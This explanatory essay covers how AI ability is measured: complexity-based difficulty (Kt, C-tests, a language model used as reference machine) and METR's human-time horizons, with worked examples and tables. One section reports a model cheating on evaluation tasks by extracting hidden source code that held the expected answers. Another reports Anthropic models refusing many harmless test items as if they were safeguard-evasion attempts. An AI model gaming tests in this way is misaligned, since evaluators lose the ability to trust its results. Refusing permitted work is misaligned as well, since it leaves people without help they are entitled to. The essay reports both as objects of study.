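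The 50% point also doesn't show how an agent performs at other difficulties. Trabin and Weiss drew curves for three hypothetical people who all cross 50% at the same difficulty. One answers the easiest questions almost perfectly and the hardest not at all. The other two get only about 80% of some very easy questions right but still succeed on some very hard ones, perhaps because they are careless and guess well. Reporting only the 50% point would make all three look equally able, even though the first is more reliable on easy questions.

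Also reporting an 80% point recovers part of this information. On decreasing curves, no rescaling can reverse the order of the agents at either point. But if different agents lead at the two points, as D does at 50% and C does at 80%, someone still has to decide which success rate matters more.

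## Can difficulty be defined by the complexity of the solution?

An agent characteristic curve requires a difficulty value for every item. Features such as the size of a maze or the number of smells to remember can measure difficulty within one kind of task, but they don't give maze tasks and smell tasks a common scale. Algorithmic information theory offers a more general measure, based on the length and running time of the programs that solve a task.

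### Kolmogorov complexity and Levin's Kt

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a few lines of code print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. K depends on the reference machine, the computer or language that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other, but that amount can be large.

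No method can compute K for every string, because a shorter program might still be running and nobody can tell whether it will ever output the string. Levin's Kt avoids this by also counting running time:

Kt = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of its running time in steps)

Once we have a program with a total of 18, we need to run each shorter program only until its own total reaches 18.

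Kt also tells us how long a systematic search for a program would take. Leonid Levin's universal search assumes no knowledge of the problem except how to check an answer, and it works in rounds:

1. Set a budget of computing steps, and double it in every round.
2. Divide the budget among all programs, halving a program's share for each extra bit of length.
3. Run each program for its share of the steps, and stop if one gives the required output.

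A program of ℓ bits gets a 1/2^ℓ share of the budget, so if it needs τ steps, it finishes once the budget reaches 2^ℓ × τ. The logarithm of that budget is ℓ + log₂ τ. Suppose one program for a string has 10 bits and takes 1,024 steps, while another has 14 bits and takes 16 steps. The first finishes at a budget of about a million steps (2^20) and the second at about 262,000 (2^18). K is therefore 10, the length of the shorter program, while Kt is 18, the logarithm of the smaller budget.

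No general search method is faster than this one by more than a constant factor, though the constant can be huge. A solver that already knows something about the problem can be much faster, so Kt gives an upper limit on the effort but doesn't predict how long a particular person or model will take.

The search is over programs rather than strings, which changes the result for Toby's problem of outputting 10 million alternating bits. Yudkowsky's measure gave a solution 9,999,999 bits because almost no strings qualify. Under Kt, the problem's difficulty is the length of a very short program plus about 23 bits for 10 million steps of running time, so it counts as easy, as Toby said.

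### The C-test

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test in 1998, and Hernández-Orallo published a second paper on it in 2000. The test-taker sees a series of letters and has to give the next one. The difficulty, h, is the series' Kt on a very simple reference machine, which the designers found by enumerating programs. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives three examples:

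| Difficulty | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first series skips two letters each time. The second alternates between a series that runs backward (a, z, y, x) and one that takes every other letter (a, c, e, g).

A series can have several sensible continuations, so the designers kept only series they called unquestionable, where no program of similar length predicts a different next letter. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that fails this requirement. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, but d if the rule is to write one a and then every later letter twice.

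The score adds up the success rates at each difficulty:

score = Σ h^e × (share of series of difficulty h that the agent solved)

With e = 0, all difficulties count equally and the score is the area under the agent characteristic curve. With e = 1, a success at difficulty 10 counts twice as much as one at difficulty 5, as in the first points system applied to agents C and D. Those agents tie when e = 0, but D wins when e = 1. The evaluator therefore has to choose the weights.

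In preliminary experiments, people solved fewer series as the difficulty rose, and their results correlated with their IQ test scores. This suggests that even a very simple machine can rank letter series roughly as people do. But it can't take knowledge into account. The series m, t, w, t, f is easy for anyone who thinks of the days of the week, while a machine with no English has to list the letters one by one. Calculating the difficulties also took a lot of computation. According to Shane Legg and Joel Veness, whom Hernández-Orallo quotes, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program takes more than 2 trillion program runs.

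### Legg and Hutter's weights

Legg and Hutter applied the same theory to interactive environments, where an agent acts and collects rewards. Their measure is an average over all environments:

score = Σ 2^−K(environment) × (agent's expected reward in that environment)

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. There are more long descriptions than short ones, which partly offsets this, but how much depends on the code used to write the environments. Hernández-Orallo compares codes with 4-bit and 12-bit characters, each with one character reserved to mark the end. If every program describes a different environment, programs of up to 11 characters get half the total weight in the 4-bit code, compared with programs of up to about 2,840 characters in the 12-bit code. The total is finite in either code, so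 the combined weight of the environments at each level of complexity has to shrink toward zero as complexity grows.

The choice of reference machine matters even more, because it determines the weights. Suppose environment X takes 10 bits to describe on one machine and 15 on another, and environment Y takes 15 and 10. An agent that succeeds only in X scores 32 times as much as an agent that succeeds only in Y on the first machine, and one thirty-second as much on the second. A difference of 5 bits would hardly matter between two strings with complexities in the thousands, but the formula gives the most weight to the simplest environments, where such a difference matters most. Hernández-Orallo calls the formula a "metadefinition" because, with a suitable machine, it can produce virtually any performance measure.

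A complex environment also isn't necessarily difficult. A video game with thousands of rules may be winnable by holding down one button. Go is very hard to play well, even though its rules fit on a page. The distinction between the complexity of the environment and that of the solution didn't arise in the C-test, because the program that generates a series is also the solution.

### Difficulty as the length of the shortest acceptable policy

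The 2014 note therefore defines a task's difficulty by its solution, as the length in bits of the shortest acceptable policy. A policy is a program for acting in the task, and it is acceptable if its expected result is at least 1 − ε, where 1 is a perfect result and ε is a tolerance chosen by the evaluator. The tolerance allows for the small mistakes that even a very good policy may make. Without it, the definition would measure how complex a policy must be to achieve the best possible result.

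Defining difficulty by the complexity of the solution works only for tasks with many instances. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) uses the example of a dolphin that had to choose the board with fewer dots from a pair. If the test consisted of a single pair, "choose left" might be an acceptable policy, and it is far shorter than any program that counts dots. With enough random pairs, memorized answers stop working. The paper also counts the effort of checking a policy as part of difficulty, since a task with random elements may need many trials to show whether a policy is good enough.

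With difficulty defined, the total score splits into two parts:

score = Σ over difficulties w(h) × [Σ over tasks of difficulty h: p(task | h) × A(agent, task)]

A is 1 if the agent's result is acceptable and 0 otherwise. The inner sum is the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, which is the height of its characteristic curve at h. The evaluator chooses w(h), the weight given to each difficulty, and p(task | h), how often each task appears among those of the same difficulty.

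Hernández-Orallo proves that an agent's total stays finite even if w(h) is 1 for every difficulty h. Suppose an agent's program is 80 bits long. Any task it performs acceptably has an acceptable policy of 80 bits, namely the agent itself, so the task's difficulty is at most 80. The agent's curve is therefore zero beyond 80, and if difficulties are whole numbers starting at 1, its total can't exceed 80.

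So the weights don't need to shrink as difficulty grows, unlike Legg and Hutter's. But the proof doesn't show that equal weights are right, because w(h) = h would also give a finite total. It also doesn't show where a modern system's curve falls. A language model with 14 billion parameters stored at four bits each takes up 56 billion bits, far beyond the range of any test. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) suggests stopping at 200 bits, because searching through policies of that length without prior knowledge is already extremely hard.

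Choosing how to weight tasks of the same difficulty is harder. The C-test could draw series at random from a finite set, but infinitely many interactive tasks can share one shortest policy. Hernández-Orallo proposes weighting them by 2^−K(task) within each difficulty, which again favors simple environments and makes the result depend on the reference machine. These problems matter less than in Legg and Hutter's measure, because tasks that any policy solves have the lowest difficulty and tasks that no policy solves have infinite difficulty.

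The mix of tasks still affects scores. Suppose difficulty 50 contains mazes and card games, and an agent solves 90% of the mazes and 30% of the card games. The agent's success rate at that difficulty is 60% if half the tasks are mazes and 45% if a quarter are. Domains are therefore still weighted, but at each point on the curve instead of in the overall total.

### Running time breaks the proof

The definition above counts only a policy's length, while the C-test used Kt, which adds the logarithm of the number of steps. If difficulty is measured this way, a short agent can succeed at very difficult tasks. An agent of 50 bits might solve a task by brute force in 2^100 steps. If no other policy does better, the task's difficulty is 50 + 100 = 150. Another task might take the same agent 2^1,000 steps, for a difficulty of 1,050. The agent's curve may therefore never reach zero, and with equal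 weights the total may be infinite.

Hernández-Orallo suggests weights that decline with difficulty, a fixed range of difficulties, or a limit on the number of steps. With a limit of 2^30 steps, an agent of 80 bits can't succeed at any task of difficulty above 110. The problem is mostly theoretical because real tests always have time limits, but without a time limit, the proof that declining weights are unnecessary fails.

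### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo's 2026 test, C-test ONE, replaces the simple machine with a language model. A program is now a description in words or pseudocode, such as "the kings and queens of England", and the model runs it by generating text. The description's length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to each token, a word or part of a word. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 adds ten.

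The start of the series comes before the description in the model's input, so the description has to supply only what the start doesn't reveal. A series such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 needs no description. The difficulty is the length of the shortest description that works, plus the base-two logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses, including its reasoning.

This makes it possible for a weak model to set questions for a stronger one. The weak model has to follow a rule that it has been given, while the model taking the test has to discover the rule from its results. The items go through four stages:

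1. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash writes a rule on a given theme, with a target number of facts to recall and operations to perform.
2. In a separate context, the same model runs the rule repeatedly, and the item is valid only if the results agree.
3. Gemini writes rival rules that match the terms shown but then diverge. If a rival costs little more than the cheapest known description of the series, the series has to show more terms, up to 60.
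4. The reference machine sees those terms and tries various descriptions. The item is certified if one of them leads to the right continuation.

The third stage measures the complexity of the rules without assuming access to the series. Otherwise "repeat the terms above, then change" would have almost no complexity, and every series would have a simple competing rule.

One item cycles through Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The 13 terms shown include only four tastes. The reference machine failed with no description and with "basic tastes", but it succeeded with "5 basic tastes", which indicated that one was missing. That description contributed 31.6 bits, and 1,184 tokens of running time added 10.2, for a difficulty of 41.8. The models that failed also often left out umami.

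Three small models served as reference machines, each with its own set of certified items. Of the 151 items generated, 107 were valid. Of those, 51 were certified using Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, 32 using Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-8B, and 38 using Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning.

### How well the difficulties predict results

Twelve other models took the test: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI; Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic; four of Google's Gemini models (3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash); and two small open models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each had three attempts at every item and had to get the next five terms all right. The table shows the success rates for the items certified by Qwen3-14B:

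| Difficulty in bits | Items | All twelve models | Six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 to 100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100 to 150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150 to 190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between Kt and success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. This is strong evidence that a measure calculated without any of these models' results can predict which problems will be hard for them, at least for series of this kind.

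This result is weaker evidence for the exact formula. Description length without running time gave a correlation of −0.78, and counting the characters in Gemini's original rule gave −0.68. Hernández-Orallo couldn't statistically separate Kt from the other complexity measures, and he accepts that leaving out running time would be justified for this set of items. Even a running time of a million tokens would add only 20 bits. He keeps running time in the formula for theoretical reasons and because it may matter more in longer tasks.

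A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted curve crosses 50%. For the ten models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, ability and the index had a rank correlation of +0.76 and a linear correlation of +0.87 (interval 0.53 to 0.97). This agreement with an independent measure is reassuring, but the models range from Flash-Lite to GPT-5.6 Sol, so they are easy to put in roughly the right order.

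Anthropic's newer models refused many items, perhaps because the strange text resembled an attempt to get around their safeguards, so Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass refused requests to another model. That other model answered about two fifths of the items for Fable 5.1 and a tenth for Opus 5. Treating the remaining refusals and unfinished answers as missing data instead of failures left the correlation at −0.79.

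### Changing the reference machine

The correlation between Kt and success weakened to −0.72 when Phi-4-reasoning replaced Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, and to −0.53 when Qwen3-8B replaced it. Qwen3-8B couldn't certify most of the hard items, so its scale covers less of the range where strong models start to fail.

The measured difficulty of an individual item can vary widely between models. One item begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5, which is the months spelled backwards, cut to three letters and numbered. The description "Month names reversed" was enough for Qwen3-14B, giving a difficulty of 50 bits. Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning needed the whole rule, which raised the difficulty to 114 and 128 bits respectively.

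The ranking of the models taking the test changes much less, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 for each pair of machines. There are some exceptions. The next table gives approximate abilities in bits, taken as the midpoint between the difficulties where the fitted curve crosses two thirds and one third:

| Model | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 239 | 152 |
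| Claude Opus 5 | 151 | 221 | 153 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 143 | 205 | 142 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 125 | 98 |

Haiku is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the first scale and behind it on the other two.

The method is also biased towards the reference machine. A machine can certify only items for which it can follow some description, so Hernández-Orallo left all three machines out of the main comparison. He then gave Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning the 28 items that both had certified. Each machine's successes were better predicted by the difficulties computed from that machine than by those computed from the other. The rank correlation was stronger by 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and 0.07 for Phi-4-reasoning. The two sets of difficulties predicted the successes of the other twelve models about equally well.

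These difficulties depend on the knowledge built into one reference machine, not on which models take the test. Hernández-Orallo points out that the test favours the English language and Western culture, and suggests that other reference machines could represent other cultures. Using an explicit reference machine makes the choice of background knowledge more transparent than using a population of test-takers.

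### Where the estimates can go wrong

Most errors make items look harder than they are, because the program tries only some of the possible descriptions and may miss one that takes fewer bits. Two of the ten items above 190 bits have descriptions that spell out lists such as the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved both items on most attempts, and further searching lowered the estimated difficulty of each.

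Solution complexity can also underestimate difficulty when a rule is short to state but produces no visible pattern. For example, no solver could guess from the terms of a sequence that each one is the first byte of a cryptographic hash. The test avoids such items only because its reference machines can't calculate a hash. If those machines could run code, the test would rate these items as easy.

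Three of the 51 items that Qwen3-14B certified still have a simpler reading than the intended one. In one, the rule keeps only the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but all five numbers shown are below 10, so that step doesn't change any of them. Removing the three items strengthens the correlation to −0.84.

The evidence is weakest at the highest difficulties, where the test is supposed to be most useful. Hernández-Orallo describes a "supra-intelligence window" from 190 to 380 bits, where GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve is below one third. Only ten items lie in that range, and all depend on Qwen3-14B alone. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%. The test shows that a much weaker model can certify questions that a frontier model mostly fails, but it doesn't locate the frontier model's limit precisely.

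### Is it a ratio scale?

Hernández-Orallo argues that bits form a ratio scale with a true zero, like temperature in kelvin, so an ability of 160 would be twice an ability of 80. If so, changing the reference machine should multiply every ability by the same number, as converting metres to feet does for lengths.

His check is somewhat encouraging. Abilities under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, and straight lines fitted between the machines miss zero by only 7, 1 and 3 bits. But two of the twelve models are so weak that their abilities are near zero on every scale, which pulls the lines toward zero. Without those two models, the lines are still compatible with passing through zero, but the margins of error are wider.

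The fitting method also adds artificial successes for every model at zero bits. These matter little for Qwen3-14B, since removing or doubling them changes no ability by more than 6 bits. A larger problem is that the abilities of 205, 221 and 239 in the table are extrapolations, because the hardest item certified by Qwen3-8B has a difficulty of 190.

The ratios between models' abilities are not very stable either. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is 2.08 times that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite under Qwen3-14B, 1.91 times under Qwen3-8B and 1.55 times under Phi-4-reasoning. With so few items, these differences could be due to chance, so the results neither confirm nor rule out a ratio scale.

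A more basic objection is that ability ratios depend on the unit of time used in Kt. Running time enters Kt as a logarithm, so changing the unit adds a constant to every difficulty. If the test counted arithmetic operations instead of tokens, each token from a model with 14 billion parameters would take roughly 28 billion operations, which would add about 35 bits to every item and every ability. The ratio of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's would fall from 2.08 to 1.74, even though their answers would be the same.

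Even when measured in tokens, no item's difficulty is close to zero. The easiest items have difficulties of 7 or 8 bits because the reference machine always uses some tokens to answer. Leaving out running time would give a natural zero for items the machine can solve without a description, but which items those are would depend on the machine. Qwen3-14B continued one series with no description, while Phi-4-reasoning needed a hint that brought the series' difficulty to 84 bits. Changing the unit can't remove this disagreement, because zero stays zero in any unit.

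Differences in bits are more reliable than ratios, because subtracting one ability from another cancels the extra 35 bits. In a universal search, each additional bit doubles the effort. But the size of the difference still depends on the reference machine, since a 10-bit gap under Qwen3-14B is typically about 15 bits under Qwen3-8B.

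## Can human working time serve as the difficulty scale?

Hours are much easier to relate to people's work than bits of program length. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, therefore uses human working time as a difficulty scale, mostly for software tasks. Its measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The system's own working time, which is usually much shorter, doesn't count.

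### Timing people and fitting a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The 66 shortest are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. The longest take up to 30 hours. The method has four steps:

1. Professionals attempt each task against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Times of one hour and four hours, for example, give two hours.
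2. Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. A logistic curve is fitted to each system's results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis.
4. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

The curve is the familiar one from item response theory, with log time as the difficulty:

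P = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the system's 50% horizon and β is the slope of its curve. The formula also gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

Suppose agents M and N each attempt five equally weighted tasks. N fails a tenth of its attempts at the one-minute task, and otherwise the two agents do equally well.

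| Human time | 1 min | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 256 min | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent M, results | 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 40% | | |
| Agent M, fitted curve | 99.6% | 98% | 92% | 73% | 37% | 158 min | 44 min |
| Agent N, results | 90% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 40% | | |
| Agent N, fitted curve | 98% | 94% | 85% | 68% | 45% | 194 min | 27 min |

N is the weaker agent but has the longer 50% horizon. N failed the one-minute task, which would be very improbable on M's curve, so the curve fitted to N's results is shallower. It is lower than M's for medium-length tasks and higher for long ones.

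This happens with real systems too. In a March study of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

Failures on long tasks can distort the curve in the other direction. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four hours. The fitted curve crossed 50% at 59 minutes, even though the model solved most of the one-to-two-hour tasks.

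### Difficulty from people instead of agents

Unlike item response theory, METR measures task difficulty by human working time rather than by the tested agents' results, so one agent's results can't change another's time horizon. Each agent, rather than each task, has its own slope, as in Lumsden's account of the person characteristic curve. A drawback is that all tasks that take people the same time count as equally difficult, although Kwa and colleagues found that such tasks vary widely in difficulty for AI systems.

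The scale still depends on which people METR timed. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour task is therefore best read as two hours for somebody new to the project. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the sample of people as very small and biased towards METR's peers.

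METR also ignores failed human attempts when it measures task length, so a task that half the people fail can have the same length as one that everybody finishes. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original suite succeeded. Thomas Kwa defends leaving out the failures in a January note on limitations for METR (2026), saying that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. He adds that counting failures as evidence of a longer task would increase the measured lengths. Even replacing the geometric mean with an ordinary average would raise them by about 25%.

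### The measured horizons

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
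| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Changing the tasks lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, but the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

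These values predate March 2026, when METR fixed a fitting error that had made recent models' curves too shallow and so inflated their 50% horizons. The fix lowered those horizons by up to 20%, after which Claude Opus 4.6's was 11 hours 59 minutes. The latest model listed in METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026. METR warned when adding it that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

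The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of them and used estimates for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, so few results constrain the right-hand end of a strong model's curve.

### What "reliably" changes

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 1 hour 10 minutes. In the original suite, 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, but here the gap is a factor of ten. Part of that gap comes from the method:

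| Method for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Usual curve, adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Usual curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |

The approximate values come from undoing the noise adjustments that METR reports. With a shared slope, the gap is a factor of about five. The shared-slope version also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative METR tried, which suggests that the factor of ten is partly an artefact of fitting a separate slope for each model.

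Human times are very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely too long, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the suite. METR is very uncertain how much to lower those horizons to correct for this, and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

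Removing the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, almost entirely because the model did well on a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR regards the scores as legitimate and sees the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The 80% horizon is also not a separate measurement. It comes from a curve with only two parameters, so better results on very long tasks can make the curve shallower and lower the 80% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

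An agent's chance of success on an individual task can also be far from 50%, even when the task's length matches the agent's 50% horizon. According to METR's tracker, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its horizon. It never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps with only some of the tasks.

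### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

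| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

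### Weighting related tasks

The tasks in the suite come in families, and an agent that solves one member of a family is more likely to solve the others. METR therefore weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the family's total weight is 4. The total would be 16 if METR weighted tasks equally and 1 if it weighted families equally.

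The square root is a compromise and, like the weights in a domain sum, it depends on how the tasks are grouped. Relabelling the family of 16 as two families of eight would raise its total weight from 4 to about 5.7. But METR found that dropping the family weights changed horizons by less than 10%. The choice of tasks matters much more, often making horizons uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

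### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine benchmarks, using published scores and often rough estimates of human time. On software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and horizons doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, and its horizon doubled about every 20 months.

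One agent can therefore have very different horizons in different domains, and its horizon on a mixed suite depends on the share of tasks from each domain. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 120 minutes for coding and 2 minutes for computer use, and its odds of success halve with each doubling of task length. Its overall success rate falls to 50% at a task length of about 15 minutes if half the tasks at every length are coding tasks, and at 63 minutes if three quarters are.

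In some domains, the available measure of length hardly predicts success. On questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long, so the 50% point is a poor measure of its ability. METR excludes a benchmark if, for more than half the models, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

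This rule is sensible, but it means the published horizons come only from domains where the scale works. Video length is also a poor substitute for working time, because a person can often skip to the relevant part.

### Comparing human time with estimated difficulty

Researchers can check METR's scale by estimating task difficulties from AI results and comparing them with human times. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to several benchmarks at once, including METR's original 170 tasks. On those tasks, a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

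That strongly supports the scale overall, though a high figure is easier to reach when task times range from seconds to many hours. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the corresponding figure was 45%, but 92.3% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the real ones. The Cybench test left out challenges that no model had solved.

Liu and colleagues also estimated that horizons double about every six months. They present this as an independent reproduction of METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because they used METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours.

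In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a version of the Rasch model in which difficulty can be any smooth increasing function of log human time, using results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. The fitted curve was close to a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires a much smaller increase in ability than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

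Their model predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's curve with a shared slope did, on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agreed for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch matters more for the history of the trend than for current models.

Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their estimated abilities, which then matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The horizons from their own model matched METR's less closely. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's graph may be tracking Rasch ability more than human time.

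*How to game the METR plot* argues that horizons may add little information beyond average accuracy. If all agents attempt the same tasks and share one slope, their 50% horizons do rank them exactly as their weighted success rates do, for the same reason that raw scores determine Rasch abilities. Human time still adds a unit that people can interpret and a way to compare agents that attempted different tasks.

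### Length and difficulty

A task can take a long time because it is hard or because there is a lot of it. Adding up a thousand columns of figures takes longer than finding one subtle bug, but few people would call it more difficult. If METR's tasks were long because there was a lot to do, a growing time horizon might show only that AI systems had become better at working for longer.

METR responds in its tracker that a task has to be a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a 1,000-hour task. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

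The reply deals with mere repetition, but a coherent task can still be long because it has many easy steps. METR's comparison of domains suggests that time may predict success because an agent has to get every step right. It notes Toby Ord's observation that this would produce an exponential curve instead of a logistic one. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of human work, its success rate falls to 80% at 22 minutes and 50% at 69 minutes. The second horizon is 3.1 times the first, and this ratio would be the same for any constant chance of a mistake.

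The measured ratios are larger, between 4 and 6 in the original suite, though the logistic fit may exaggerate them. GPT-5's results are harder to reconcile with a constant chance of a mistake. If it had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, six attempts would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of them. This happened on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Tasks that take people equally long must therefore vary widely in difficulty for GPT-5.

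## Can several ability scales replace a single one?

GPT-5 gets uneven results on tasks of equal length, which would be easier to explain if the tasks require different abilities. One two-hour task may require a lot of chemistry and another a long chain of deductions, and an agent can be good at one and bad at the other. A single difficulty scale treats such differences as noise. Multidimensional models instead estimate several abilities for each agent and how much each task demands of each ability.

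### When one ability can make up for another

Multidimensional item response theory replaces the item characteristic curve with a surface that gives the chance of success for every combination of abilities. The shape of the surface depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives the example of recognising a person, where an agent can rely on the voice if the image is too noisy. But an agent that can't read French will fail a word problem in French however good its arithmetic is.

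In the simplest formulas for two abilities, g₁ and g₂ are the agent's abilities minus the item's demands:

- Compensatory: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(g₁ + g₂))
- Non-compensatory: P = 1 / (1 + e^−g₁) × 1 / (1 + e^−g₂)

Suppose a problem requires both French and arithmetic. Agent Q's French is three units above the required level, but its arithmetic is three units below. Agent R is exactly at the required level in both.

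| Agent | French gap | Arithmetic gap | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | +3 | −3 | 50% | 4.5% |
| R | 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The compensatory formula gives both agents the same chance of success. Under the non-compensatory formula, Q almost always fails, and R succeeds a quarter of the time because it needs both skills and has a 50% chance on each. Improving R's French alone could not raise its success rate above 50%. An agent's 50% point on one scale can therefore depend on its other abilities.

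We also can't tell from results alone what the abilities in a compensatory model are. We could replace French and arithmetic with their sum and their difference, adjust each item's weights to match, and get exactly the same predictions. Researchers who estimate the dimensions from results have to decide afterwards what each one means.

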